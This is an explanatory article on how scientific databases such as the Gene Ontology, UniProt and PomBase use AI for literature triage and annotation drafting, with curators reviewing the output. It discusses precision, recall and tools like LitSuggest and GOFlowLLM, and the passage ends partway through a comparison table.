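# Human review and AI autonomy in the curation of scientific databases

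## How papers become database records, and what an AI system may be allowed to decide

In a curated database, trained experts called curators extract records from publications and check them against rules. Biology has many such databases. PomBase covers the genes of fission yeast, and UniProtKB covers proteins across the tree of life. The Gene Ontology (GO) provides a shared vocabulary for what genes do and more than a million experimentally supported statements linking particular genes to its terms. Curators read each paper and decide what it established, whereas in public repositories the researchers who deposit data decide what goes in. *Biocuration* divides the curator's job into collecting data, verifying it, giving it a consistent structure and integrating it into the database.

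Biologists look up genes one at a time when they plan an experiment, and they also feed the records to software in bulk. A laboratory that compares diseased and healthy tissue may find several hundred genes whose activity differs between the two. Enrichment analysis identifies the functions that appear among those genes more often than chance would predict. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gene Ontology as the standard tool for this analysis, and also lists disease-gene prioritisation and the training of AI models among its uses.

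Many databases display records that were made elsewhere. Ensembl, UniProtKB, NCBI Gene, GeneCards and Wikipedia all display GO annotations, according to *Expanding the horizons of microRNA bioinformatics*. In *Empowering biological knowledgebases*, Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026) count 1.2 million GO annotations that curators made by hand from experiments, and over a billion more that people and programs inferred from those, mostly by assigning a well-studied gene's function to related genes in other species. An error in an original record can therefore spread widely before anyone notices it, which is why curators aim for an error rate close to zero.

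### One paper, step by step

MicroRNAs are a convenient example. A microRNA is a short piece of RNA, about 22 letters long, that pairs with a messenger RNA (the working copy of a gene from which the cell builds a protein) and reduces how much of that protein the cell makes. Biologists call this silencing. They usually test for it by attaching the tail of the target's messenger RNA to the gene for luciferase, an enzyme that gives off light, and adding the microRNA. If the light dims, but stays bright when they mutate the binding site, the microRNA binds that target and silences it.

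A curator first has to find the paper that reports such a result. PomBase and the Alliance of Genome Resources, a consortium of databases for laboratory organisms, begin with an automated query to PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for each organism they cover. Finding papers is harder for databases that collect one kind of fact, such as chemical reactions, from all species, because no single keyword matches all the relevant papers and only those.

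In the next step, triage, curators or classifiers discard papers on the wrong species, set aside reviews and methods papers, and flag the rest by data type so that each paper reaches the team that handles that type.

The curator then works out which molecules the paper is about. One gene may appear under several names, and matching each name to a single permanent identifier takes time. *Representation of non-coding RNA-mediated regulation of gene expression using the Gene Ontology* (Antonazzo, Gaudet and colleagues, 2024) describes papers that give a microRNA's sequence only inside a diagram, sometimes printed backwards, with no indication of which of two similar molecules it is. The curator types out the sequence by hand and searches for a match. Sometimes the paper gives too little information to identify the molecule, and the finding never enters the database.

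Choosing the ontology term takes the most judgement. An ontology is a controlled vocabulary whose terms are defined and linked to one another, usually from general to specific. The Gene Ontology (GO) has almost 40,000 terms. For microRNAs, GO curators follow a decision tree first published in *Guidelines for the functional annotation of microRNAs using the Gene Ontology* (Huntley, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2016). They do not annotate a target that a computer program has only predicted. If the experiment shows binding and silencing, the curator looks for the mechanism. If the amount of messenger RNA falls, the curator uses the specific term for silencing by messenger RNA destabilisation. If the amount of protein falls but the amount of messenger RNA does not, as happened when researchers applied the mouse microRNA miR-1 to the gene *HDAC4*, the right term is silencing by inhibition of translation.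 If the mechanism was not established, the curator uses the general parent term. All three terms produce a valid-looking record, so a wrong choice cannot be detected from the record's format.

The result is an annotation, one structured record that links an entity to a term and gives the evidence and source. The example below from Huntley and colleagues, for the human microRNA miR-21, uses the term's current name and appears next to a PomBase record that Wood and colleagues reproduce.

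| Field | MicroRNA record | Fission yeast record |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | human miR-21 (RNAcentral URS000039ED8D_9606) | histone H2A alpha (*hta1*) |
| GO term | miRNA-mediated post-transcriptional gene silencing (GO:0035195) | chromatin-protein adaptor activity (GO:0140463) |
| Target | regulates expression of human *SPRY2* (Ensembl ENSG00000136158) | the protein Crb2 |
| Evidence code | omitted from the printed example | IMP |
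| Source | PubMed 23239100 | PubMed 24806815 |

A second annotation from the same paper records that miR-21 acts by binding the *SPRY2* messenger RNA. Each GO annotation covers one characteristic, so a single paper often yields several. The PomBase record, for example, is one of 50 from its source paper.

The evidence code is a standard label for the kind of support behind an annotation. IMP, "inferred from mutant phenotype", means that researchers altered the gene and inferred its function from what changed. IBA means that curators inferred the function from the gene's evolutionary ancestry. IEA, "inferred from electronic annotation", means that a program assigned the function. A user who distrusts computed annotations can filter them out by code.

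Provenance is the wider record of where an annotation came from, meaning the paper, the passage, the person or program, and the date. This record is often incomplete. GO curators normally cite only the article, as Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) point out in *GOFlowLLM*, so anyone who doubts a record has to reread the whole paper to find the sentence or figure behind it.

During review, programs catch formal errors, such as a cross-reference to an identifier that no longer exists, but only someone who understands the experiment can judge whether it supports the claim. If an AI system drafted the annotation, GO requires a trained curator to make that judgment. GO then publishes its contents in dated releases and keeps the old ones, because the same analysis may give different results on different releases.

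Database records may still need revision after release. Biologists once thought the human protein STK19 was a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules, but later work found no such activity and linked it to DNA repair. The vocabulary also changes. Aleksander and colleagues report that GO's editors added 768 terms and withdrew 4,173 over roughly three years to July 2025. When the editors withdrew a small group of terms for proteins that bind modified histones, curators had to revisit more than 2,000 annotations. Some old records are correct but less specific than they could be. MicroRNA curators could not use the term for destabilisation until late 2021, so many earlier annotations have only the general term.

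Wood and colleagues estimate that there are roughly 100 to 200 full-time professional curators worldwide. Europe PMC, a public archive of life-science literature, holds about 37 million research article records, or between 185,000 and 370,000 for each curator. This ratio overstates the workload, since only a few percent of papers contain anything to curate, but there are still too few curators. GO's curators drew new experimental annotations from about 15,000 papers in three years. For microRNAs, Green and colleagues estimate that curation takes half an hour per paper, and they count 1,400 articles curated in a decade. The wider field, which studies RNA that does not code for protein, has produced over 230,000 papers since 2000.

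### Agency and editorial control

Large language models can now attempt most of the steps above, and a database that lets them faces two separate questions. The first is how much agency the AI system has, meaning how far it can choose which papers to read, which entities and terms to record, and which tools to use and in what order. The second is who has editorial control, the power to decide what the database publishes, corrects or withdraws. The two are easy to confuse because a human curator usually exercises both, but software can have a great deal of one and none of the other.

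An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. Wood and colleagues report that several groups, including GO and the fruit fly database FlyBase, are testing agents for curation. Such an agent can retrieve information, check it against further sources, and propose annotations with the supporting text attached. *CurateGPT* (2024) describes a similar tool, whose agents search ontologies and outside databases and link each claim to the data behind it. Both designs leave the method largely to the agent, but users of the database don't see its proposals until a curator accepts them.

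Curators of Rfam, a database of non-coding RNA families, attach GO terms to a family as a whole. A program then copies those terms to the RNAs assigned to that family and marks each new annotation IEA, with the family's identifier as its source. The program reads no papers and weighs no evidence. It has essentially no agency, yet its output goes into public databases without a curator approving each record. This practice is ordinary and much older than language models. Of some 108,000 GO annotations for non-coding RNAs, Aleksander and colleagues class about 90,000 as computationally inferred. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *A crowdsourcing open platform for literature curation in UniProt* that UniProtKB has long kept a whole section for automated annotation, TrEMBL, beside the expert-curated Swiss-Prot.

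Two databases can apply different publication rules to the same AI system. GOFlowLLM, built by Green and colleagues, leads a language model through the microRNA decision tree one yes-or-no question at a time. GO will not accept its annotations until a curator has reviewed them, while RNAcentral, a database of non-coding RNA, already shows them to the public, labelled as the work of a language model. The tool has the same agency in both cases. Green and colleagues now want to give later versions more agency, so that the tool determines which entities to annotate with which terms. They could do that without changing the point at which a curator must approve the result.

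The two interact, though. People keep a good deal of control over a rigid script by checking its rule in advance. If the terms attached to an Rfam family are right, and the program assigns RNAs to families correctly, then the copied terms should mostly be right too. This works less well with an agent. Wood and colleagues warn that agents may pick poor tools, get stuck in loops, or combine steps in unexpected ways that carry an error forward. As a system gets more freedom, people can learn less about its output by checking its instructions, and they need to check the output itself more.

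### Levels of automation

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. The framework has four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Designers can set the level of automation for each function independently, from fully manual to fully automatic.

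The scheme fits curation fairly well. Search and triage acquire the information. Identifying the molecules and reading the experiment are analysis, the choice of term is the decision, and publication is the action. Set out this way, the main arrangements that databases use or have proposed look like this:

| Arrangement | Finding and sorting papers | Reading the evidence | Choosing the term | Publishing |
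|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts papers | AI, with spot checks | curator | curator | curator |
| AI drafts and a curator approves each record | AI or curator | AI, then curator | AI proposes, curator decides | curator |
| AI records appear under a label before review | AI | AI | AI | automatic; curators may correct later |
| Agents do the whole task | agent | agent | agent | agent, within rules that people set and audit |

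The individual curator has editorial control in the second row but not in the third. The system's agency need not change between these rows, since both allow either a tool tied to a flowchart or an agent that plans its own work. Only the last row requires high agency. There, people exercise control through rules and audit samples, which are random sets of records that experts check to estimate the overall error rate.

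Parasuraman and colleagues also cautioned that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. A curator who approves drafts has a different job from one who writes annotations. The draft already contains a term and a selected passage, and the curator has to notice any errors or omissions.

### Precision and recall

Comparing these arrangements requires two measures of error. Precision is the share of a system's outputs that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system finds. Suppose a batch of papers establishes 10 microRNA-target pairs, and a program writes 8 records from it, 6 of them correct. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, called the F1 score. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67.

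Precision or recall alone can mislead. If the program wrote only the two most certain records, and both were correct, precision would rise to 100% but recall would drop to 20%. If it paired every microRNA with every gene named in the same paper, recall would approach 100% but most of the records would be wrong. Published systems tend to fall between these extremes. Wood and colleagues cite a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.64 for FuncFetch, a workflow that uses the language model GPT-4 to extract the substrates of enzymes from papers. About one in seven of the substrates it extracted was wrong, and it missed more than a third of those it should have found.

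How much each kind of error matters depends on how AI and curators divide the work. When AI only sorts papers, a false positive takes a curator a few minutes to reject, while a paper the AI wrongly rejects may never be read. When a curator approves each draft, false positives do little harm as long as the curator spots them. When records are published before review, false positives go straight to users.

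Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because someone has to establish the full list of right answers first. Green and colleagues ran GOFlowLLM on 6,996 papers and obtained annotations from 1,785, then had curators check the results for 60 of those. This check tested precision, but it didn't measure how many usable findings the tool missed in the other 5,211 papers. To estimate that, curators would have to read a sample of them.

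## Letting AI sort the literature in bulk

Databases have been more willing to hand triage over to software than any other step in curation. Wood and colleagues, who want curators to keep the final say on annotations, consider the search for papers well suited to automation because a moderate rate of false positives or false negatives does little harm. A curator can usually discard an irrelevant paper after a glance at the abstract, and nothing false enters the database. *Recent major changes to TAIR* (2026), from the main database for the plant *Arabidopsis*, likewise favours tools that automate as much of triage as possible while the curator stays in charge.

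Some curators have reservations about opaque software. In *LitSieve*, Jeffryes and colleagues (2025) built a search tool on the premise that curators may avoid "black box" recommenders. The tool shows only the papers that match the curator's own query and filters, so the curator can always see why a paper was included or excluded.

### From a broad query to a ranked list

Allot, Lee and colleagues (2021) offer *LitSuggest*, a web tool for databases that no keyword query serves well. The curator supplies a list of relevant papers, and the tool looks for others like them. According to Wood and colleagues, its users include UniProtKB, the reaction database Rhea, the Complex Portal and the GWAS Catalogue, which records links between genetic variants and traits.

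*EnzChemRED, a rich enzyme chemistry relation extraction dataset* (2024) describes how one team trained LitSuggest to find papers on enzymes. The team collected 9,055 abstracts of papers that curators had already used as experimental evidence for enzyme annotations. It trained each model on four-fifths of these, along with 14,488 random PubMed abstracts as examples of irrelevant papers. LitSuggest treats each paper as an unordered collection of words from its title, abstract, journal name and other fields. Several standard classifiers score that collection, and a final model combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1. Papers that score above 0.5 count as relevant, though curators can choose a stricter cutoff. LitSuggest refines the model as curators accept or reject its suggestions.

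The team then tested the models on the abstracts it had held back, and they recognised 98% of them on average. For a more realistic test, it mixed 250 relevant papers with 100,000 others from PubMed. With a cutoff of 0.8, the best model found about 237 of the 250 papers (a recall of 94.8%) and returned about 26 wrong ones (a precision of 90.1%). Swiss-Prot curators now use this model every week. But curators had already chosen the 250 papers, so the test measured how well the model reproduces their past choices and couldn't measure how well it finds the kinds of paper they had overlooked.

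The Alliance of Genome Resources is building the Alliance Bibliographic Central, a system shared by all its member databases. *Updates to the Alliance of Genome Resources central infrastructure* (Aleksander, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens to papers after the initial PubMed queries. Some member databases already have classifiers that judge whether a paper belongs in the collection or detect the types of data it contains, and the Alliance plans to offer such classifiers to all members. Curators then remove the false positives by hand. They also tag papers with genes and topics, and a new interface will let them confirm or reject tags assigned by software. Their corrections become training data for later classifiers.

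After triage, the budding yeast database had 3,221 papers from 2022 worth curating, WormBase had 1,419, and the frog database Xenbase had 437. At that scale, curators can look at every paper the classifiers let through.

### Few papers are worth curating

UniProtKB can't narrow its search to one organism. In *On expert curation and scalability*, Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) estimated how much of the literature its curators would want. Two curators independently sorted 500 random PubMed papers from 2013 to 2015 and agreed on more than 99% of them. They put 452 papers outside UniProt's scope. Only 19 contained relevant information, and after the curators compared these with existing entries, only 10 remained for full curation. Poux and colleagues concluded that at most 2 to 3% of the papers PubMed indexes each year, or 20,000 to 25,000, are suitable for UniProt's manual curation. The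 share is small even allowing for sampling error, which alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 1% to nearly 4%, since the final group had only 10 papers.

This scarcity strongly affects what a classifier returns. Suppose that 2.5% of 1,000,000 papers are curatable, and that a classifier has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 95%, meaning that it accepts 95% of the curatable papers, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it rejects 95% of the others.

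| | Curatable | Not curatable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to curators | 23,750 | 48,750 | 72,500 |
| Rejected | 1,250 | 926,250 | 927,500 |
| Total | 25,000 | 975,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly labels 95% of the relevant papers and 95% of the irrelevant ones, but only 33% of the papers it returns are relevant. Irrelevant papers outnumber relevant ones by 39 to 1, so the 5% of irrelevant papers that it returns by mistake are about twice as numerous as the relevant papers it finds.

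A precision of 33% is still useful. Poux and colleagues estimate that UniProt's curators already evaluate 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year to curate 8,000 to 10,000, so a list of 72,500 is only slightly longer than their current workload. The curators' own searches are no more precise. When five curators looked up proteins by name over six months, 30% of the 4,680 papers they evaluated were curatable, and only 17% were both curatable and new to the database.

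If each false positive takes two minutes to discard, however, 48,750 of them take 1,625 hours, or roughly a year of one curator's time. A specificity of 99% would reduce them to 9,750 and raise precision to 71%. LitSuggest's 90% precision on enzyme papers, when only one paper in 400 was relevant, implies a specificity of about 99.97%.

### Language models as sorters

Unlike LitSuggest, which needs a long list of past examples, a language model can work from a written description of what the curator wants. Loukas, Kalaentzis and colleagues (2026) used one in *CCMRI* to build a database of microbiome studies related to climate change. Each record described a dataset and included the abstracts of any linked papers. Two curators first sorted 2,346 records by hand, which took about 25 person-weeks, and found 119 relevant ones. The team then tested nine openly available language models against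 these labels. It ran each model five times per record and accepted a record if at least three runs returned a yes.

Loukas and colleagues chose Qwen3 30B A3B, which had a recall of 93% and a precision of 35%. They gave it 2,830 further records, and it flagged 81 within four hours. A curator reviewed those in a week and confirmed 50. The researchers estimate that sorting all 2,830 by hand would have taken 30 person-weeks, so the model made the work about 30 times faster.

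Other databases also favour recall. DisProt, which covers proteins that lack a stable folded shape, ranks papers with a small language model fine-tuned on examples of relevant and irrelevant papers. *DisProt in 2026* describes the model as geared towards high recall. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* (2025) reports on AutoMAxO, a tool that searches for abstracts about treatments and drafts annotations from them. The tool returns many abstracts that mention the disease but no treatment, and experts still have to review the results.

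Larger tests come from medicine, where researchers writing systematic reviews must also pick a few eligible studies from thousands of search results. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2025) tested several models on 119,695 records, of which only about 0.2% were eligible. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, close to the imaginary classifier above, and its precision was 3.8%. GPT-3.5 missed no eligible records but rejected only 42% of the ineligible ones, which would have left about 69,000 records for people to read.

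The time saved varies a lot. The prompts in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* (2025) missed no eligible study in a regularly updated review and could have reduced manual screening by nearly 80%. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) tested 515 prompts with open models on four published reviews and found an average recall of 84%. The prompts with the best balance of precision and recall would have saved 35 to 38% of the screening, but they missed more than a quarter of the eligible studies. Newer models would probably do better, but the spread between prompts suggests that a database should measure recall on its own papers instead of relying on a figure from elsewhere.

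### Papers that nobody sees again

The case for automated triage is much weaker when it comes to false negatives. Normally nobody looks at a rejected paper again, so the error goes unnoticed. A gene whose only informative paper was rejected looks the same in the database as a gene that nobody has studied.

Triage therefore determines which findings can reach the database. Even if curators approve every published record, they can't write one from a paper they never see. Curators can also miss papers in a ranked list, even if the software rejects none, because they may run out of time before they reach the lower-ranked ones. An agent that searches the literature by itself might not leave a list of rejected papers to check.

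How much a missed paper matters depends partly on what the database is for. The staff who select articles for MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index, want software with close to 100% recall, according to *A High Recall Classifier for Selecting Articles for MEDLINE Indexing*. UniProt aims for a representative set of papers on each protein, so it can tolerate missing some. Poux and colleagues found 77 papers on the protein spastin that repeated what its entry already contained. If two papers report the same finding, and a classifier has an independent 5% chance of missing each, the chance that it misses both is 1 in 400.

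Human triage is also far from complete. Poux and colleagues estimate that UniProt curates 35 to 45% of relevant papers. The 1,250 papers lost in the example above seem minor compared with that gap, especially since the classifier finds more than twice as many curatable papers as UniProt's curators process in a year. If those papers had been lost at random, Wood and colleagues would be right that moderate error does little harm.

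A classifier's mistakes may not be random, because it learns from past choices, which reflect what curators had time and reason to select as well as what is scientifically relevant. *eGenPub, a text mining system for extending computationally mapped bibliography* (2017) points out that UniProt concentrates on the most widely studied species, so it doesn't actively annotate some organisms even when experimental data exist. A model trained on UniProt's selections could learn to favor papers on mice and yeast. When developers draw their negative examples at random from PubMed, as the LitSuggest team did, some of those examples may be relevant papers that curators hadn't reached yet, which would teach the model to reject similar papers.

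In the enzyme project, the choice of training papers strongly affected the results. The team left out papers on reactions that involve proteins and other large molecules from the training set, and the model became much less likely to retrieve papers on signalling pathways. This exclusion was deliberate and useful, but an accidental gap could have the same effect.

Pathologists use the protein Ki-67 as a marker of dividing cells. PubMed has more than 22,000 papers on it, and most of them reveal nothing about what the protein does, so curators have good reason to reject them. A classifier trained on those rejections might learn to lower a paper's score for mentioning Ki-67. But researchers eventually discovered that the protein keeps chromosomes apart during cell division, and curators would want a paper reporting such a discovery. New topics pose a similar problem. A classifier that works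 from word counts has learned nothing about terms absent from its training papers, so those terms can't raise a paper's score.

Missing a paper also does the most harm in these cases, since a finding about an obscure species or a new process may appear in only one paper.

Language models that follow written criteria avoid some of this, because they don't need a history of past selections. Their recall can still change when the material does. Loukas and colleagues measured their model's recall on aquatic and terrestrial studies, with only 44 relevant records in the test set. The 2,830 new records came mostly from other settings, and 44 of the 50 confirmed finds concerned microbes living in animals or plants, or in engineered environments. The model wrongly flagged about 8.5% of the irrelevant records in the test, but about 1% of those among the new records. The new records may have been easier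 to dismiss. Or the model may have been applying a stricter threshold, in which case its recall probably fell too. The prompt may have contributed, since it instructed the model to answer no whenever it was unsure. Loukas and colleagues report no check of the 2,749 records that the model rejected, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

### Checking the rejected papers

The direct remedy is for curators to read a random sample of the rejected papers. The sample has to be large because few rejected papers are curatable, only about one in 740 in the million-paper example. A curator who read 1,000 rejected papers would expect to find one or two curatable ones, and would find none about a quarter of the time. Finding none would still be compatible with about 2,800 missed papers, which would mean a recall of 90% instead of 95%. A sample of 10,000 would give a usable estimate and,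 at a minute per abstract, would take one curator about a month.

Curators can get more from a smaller sample by concentrating on the species and topics with the fewest training examples, where they have most reason to suspect a problem. Sampling papers that scored just below the cutoff would also turn up more errors per hour, but it would miss papers on new topics that the classifier scored very low. A sample of rejected papers also can't include any that the initial query failed to retrieve. To find those, curators need to sample the literature as a whole, as Poux and colleagues did.

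Databases can also lower the cutoff so that the classifier misses fewer papers. This gives curators more to read, and it mainly recovers papers that scored just below the old cutoff. A paper on an unfamiliar organism that scores 0.02 would still fall below any practical cutoff. Retraining the classifier on the errors found in the sample is more likely to help with such papers.

Authors can also submit papers to a database directly, without relying on the classifier. FlyBase's Fast-Track Your Paper form lets authors submit their papers and identify the genes and types of data in them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar submission system for UniProt. WormBase emails authors a form that software has already filled in and asks them to correct it. Their corrections can reveal a gene or data type that the software missed, but this method does less to recover missed papers, because the database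 must find a paper before it can contact the authors.

When curators return to a protein, they sometimes add papers they had previously left out. UniProt's curators had set aside a paper that linked variants of the gene *DENND1B* to asthma because they thought the evidence was too weak. By the time they updated the entry in 2016, other groups had produced new experimental results, and the curators added both the old paper and a new one. Poux and colleagues also report that users often tell them when an entry is incomplete.

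These routes all work best for genes and organisms that many people study. Poux and colleagues acknowledge that UniProt lacks the resources to actively curate species with small research communities. Such communities also have fewer authors to submit papers and fewer users to notice a gap. For those species, sampling may be the only reliable way to find out what the classifier is missing.

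## AI drafts the annotation and a curator approves each one

After triage, someone has to read each paper, identify the molecules and choose the terms. A language model can now write a first draft of the record, which a curator then accepts, corrects or rejects. This is usually called human-in-the-loop, because nothing the model writes takes effect until a person approves it. Wood and colleagues argue for this approach in detail.

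A January 2026 review looked at the use of AI at databases on two lists of essential life-science resources, the Global Core BioData Resources and the Core Data Resources of ELIXIR, a European research infrastructure. It reported "no known examples of AI-augmented data extraction being incorporated without human oversight" at any of them. The review gives the example of GO, where a trained curator has to check an AI-drafted annotation's evidence, accuracy and compliance with GO's standards before GO accepts it as a standard experimental annotation.

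The claim applies only to structured data. Databases already publish AI-written prose, and InterPro, a database of protein families, had more than 3,000 AI-generated descriptions by March 2024. The claim also depends on what counts as incorporating data, since RNAcentral displays GOFlowLLM's unreviewed annotations under a label. GO's rule covers experimental annotations but not computed ones, so in effect it protects the meaning of the experimental codes. A biologist who filters out computed annotations expects that an expert has judged the experiment behind each remaining annotation.

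Curators in other fields took a similar view in October 2026. *Harnessing automation and AI tools to advance data curation* (Macneil, 2026) summarises a meeting of research infrastructures from fields including chemistry, crystallography and archaeology. Participants concluded that human expertise and oversight were still essential, and that simple rule-based checks are often enough without AI. Because they work largely with data that researchers deposit, their view is only indirect evidence about databases that extract findings from papers.

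### The case for checking every record

Wood and colleagues first argue that errors in curated records spread when the records are reused. Each experimental annotation in GO supports more than 800 inferred ones on average, so a few minutes of checking at the start is worthwhile if it prevents hundreds of errors later. Developers also train and test AI systems on curated records, so an error in the database can become part of the standard by which they judge the next system.

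A second argument is that papers go out of date. Biologists first described the protein TCF25 as a transcription factor, which switches genes on or off, but recent work links it to quality control of ribosomes, the cell's protein factories. For nearly a generation, biologists also thought that a group of yeast proteins called the TTT complex remodelled chromatin, the packaging around DNA, but it helps a family of enzymes mature. Wood and colleagues warn that language models retain such outdated claims because the older papers often outnumber the corrections.

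This kind of error is hard to catch by comparing the draft with its source. A model could faithfully summarise an old paper on the TTT complex and quote a passage that fully supports the annotation, but a curator who knows the later work would still reject the draft. The argument is weaker for curators working outside their specialty, who may not know the later work. An agent that searches for newer papers might do better than such a curator, and Wood and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-checking before drafts reach a person.

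They also cite a deep-learning system that predicted the functions of 295 supposedly uncharacterised enzymes in the bacterium *E. coli*. Experts found that UniProt already listed about 30% of the predicted functions, and they could refute another 60% from the literature or biological context. The system used protein sequences rather than papers, so its error rate doesn't apply to tools that extract findings from text. But the example does show that experts may know a lot that a plausible list of results leaves out.

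Finally, the approval step lets curators measure the AI system's errors. They can log every draft they reject to track how often the model invents or misreads a finding, and every record they have to add to track how much it misses. Wood and colleagues want databases to collect both kinds of data and use them to improve the models. The count of added records is reliable only if curators read enough of the paper to notice what is missing.

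None of these arguments implies that curators must always approve each record. Wood and colleagues expect that agents may increasingly handle curation from start to finish, under curators' supervision, as methods for evaluating them improve. They defend having curators approve each record as the right policy for systems whose error rates nobody has measured well.

### GOFlowLLM turns a flowchart into questions

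GOFlowLLM, the microRNA tool built by Green and colleagues, is a practical example of this arrangement. Wood and Green are authors on each other's papers, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent endorsements, but the GOFlowLLM paper gives enough detail to judge the tool by its results.

The team started from the flowchart that GO's curators use for microRNAs and wrote a prompt for each box. For example, it expanded "Functional interaction by reporter assay?" into a full yes-or-no question. It also listed the two experiments that count, which are the luciferase test and a test that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete the microRNA's binding site and then measures the protein. The team left out less common assays so that the model would have less to interpret. Before the flowchart, it added two filters to discard papers with no binding experiment and papers on clusters of microRNAs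 that act together.

At each box, the software loads the section of the paper most likely to contain the answer. The model writes up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, then answers yes or no. It also selects a passage from the paper as evidence. The answer determines the next box, and the path ends at one of three GO terms or at a decision not to annotate.

The team used constrained decoding to keep the answers in a fixed format. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the format before the software picks one. Suppose the model gives "possibly" a probability of 60%, "yes" 30% and "no" 10%. If only "yes" and "no" are allowed, "yes" is three times as likely as "no", and the record will probably contain a plain "yes". The format is always valid,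 but the answer doesn't show the model's doubt. A curator may still find that doubt in the reasoning, which the software saves.

The same technique prevents invented quotations, because the model can only select text that occurs in the paper. It also restricts the target gene to a list of names that Europe PMC's software found in the article. In one test paper the correct gene was missing from the list, so the model couldn't report it. The model can also select a poor evidence passage if the best one is in a section that the software didn't search.

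Constrained decoding needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out commercial models available only through an interface. Green and colleagues therefore used QwQ-32B, an open model they could run on their own hardware. They acknowledge that it wasn't the best open reasoning model available, and stronger models have come out since, so their results are not an upper limit on the method's performance.

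Curators review the output in Argilla, an open-source tool for checking data. They see each question with the model's reasoning, its answer and the quoted evidence, followed by the final annotation. They judge whether the reasoning is sound, whether the evidence supports the decisions, and whether the term and the targets are correct. Ordinary GO records give the final term but not the path a curator took through the flowchart, and several paths can often lead to the same term.

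### Old papers and new ones

Green and colleagues first tested GOFlowLLM on papers that people had already curated. On 110 papers annotated before 2022, it chose the same term as the original curator in only 25. Curators then closely reviewed ten of these older papers and judged the tool's term correct in nine, although it matched the existing term in only three.

A change of guidelines in late 2021 gave curators a specific term for messenger RNA destabilisation. Where an older record has only the general term, GOFlowLLM follows the current flowchart and often chooses the specific one. An exact comparison counts this as a mismatch, although both annotations are true.

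If the change of guidelines caused the mismatches, the tool should agree much more often with recent curators, and it does. It reproduced the existing term in 34 of 42 papers annotated since 2022, or 81%. This figure is also less open to bias, because the original curators had never seen the tool's output. The reviewers who judged the tool correct on nine of the ten older papers could see its reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree.

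Curators usually go back to a record because it is wrong, so records that are merely too general tend to stay as they are. To find these, a database could run GOFlowLLM on its old papers whenever the guidelines change and ask curators to review only the records where the tool's annotation differs from the existing one.

For the main run, the team gathered 6,996 open-access articles that nobody had curated for these terms. Each mentioned exactly one microRNA, by a species-specific name that made it easy to identify. The tool ran for 58 hours on four graphics processors and produced 2,538 candidate annotations from 1,785 of the articles. About 6% of those 1,785 concerned species that had no GO annotations for microRNA silencing.

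Curators checked a random sample of 60 papers and found the term correct in 52 (87%). The sample is small, and accuracy varied widely between terms.

| Term chosen by GOFlowLLM | Papers in sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| General term for silencing | 8 | 8 |
| Silencing by messenger RNA destabilisation | 42 | 39 |
| Silencing by inhibition of translation | 10 | 5 |

When the tool chose inhibition of translation, it was right only half the time. The choice between the two specific terms depends on whether the amount of messenger RNA fell, and the standard test for that is qRT-PCR. Most of the tool's errors came from misattributing the results of such an assay, which usually led it to pick a term more specific than the evidence allowed. Some papers reported the necessary test in full only in supplementary files, which the tool can't read. Others contained so many assays that the tool confused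 them.

If the sample is representative, about 240 of the 1,785 papers have a wrong term, the kind of error that approval is meant to keep out of GO. Given the pattern of errors, curators could read every translation-inhibition draft in full and spend less time on the rest.

Green and colleagues consider identifying the target gene even more important than identifying the mechanism. The tool found the right set of targets in 15 (75%) of the 20 previously curated papers that reviewers checked and in 95% of the 60 new ones. In four of the five previously curated papers it got wrong, it listed too many genes, including some that the authors had mentioned but never tested with luciferase. Green and colleagues say this accuracy is too low for GO to accept the annotations without manual review.

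With the tool, the time to curate a paper fell from about 30 minutes to between 5 and 10. Three experienced GO curators and an RNA expert did the review, and in most cases they could decide from the model's reasoning without opening the article. This probably explains much of the time saved, but it is also the main reason for caution, because a reviewer who reads only the model's reasoning may not learn what it left out.

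### What "more agency" would change

Green and colleagues "aim to give the tool more agency" in later versions, which would no longer follow a fixed flowchart. The tool now chooses among three of the roughly 26,000 biological process terms in GO. If it picks the wrong one, the annotation usually misstates the mechanism but still describes microRNA silencing. With all of the terms available, it could assign a gene to an unrelated process.

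The curator would also have more to check. Today experts choose the questions in advance, so the reviewer only has to check the answers. If the model chose the questions, the reviewer would also have to check whether they were the right ones, whether a better term existed, and whether the model had missed a gene. Those checks require knowing the ontology well and often consulting the paper. The 87% accuracy and the 5 to 10 minutes of review might not apply in that case.

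There are good reasons to try it anyway. Green and colleagues say that the flowchart method suits only findings with narrowly defined evidence, would take significant effort to extend, and would work poorly on novel biology. Most of GO's subject matter has no such flowchart, so a tool that can only follow one won't help with most curation.

### Other ways to divide the work

Other teams have given the model different parts of the job. *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* (Wu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow for Reactome, a database of the chains of reactions that make up biological pathways. AutoMAxO, the rare-disease tool, drafts annotations about treatments. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of GPT-4o on records from Gemma, a database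 of gene-activity experiments. *How an intern used LLMs to recover missing information* (Morton, 2026) introduces MatrixCurator, which works on tables of anatomical traits in the database MorphoBank.

| Tool | What the model decides | What the curator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Reactome workflow | how relevant each abstract is to a candidate pathway, and what it shows about the gene | a summary with cited papers, relevance scores and known interactions |
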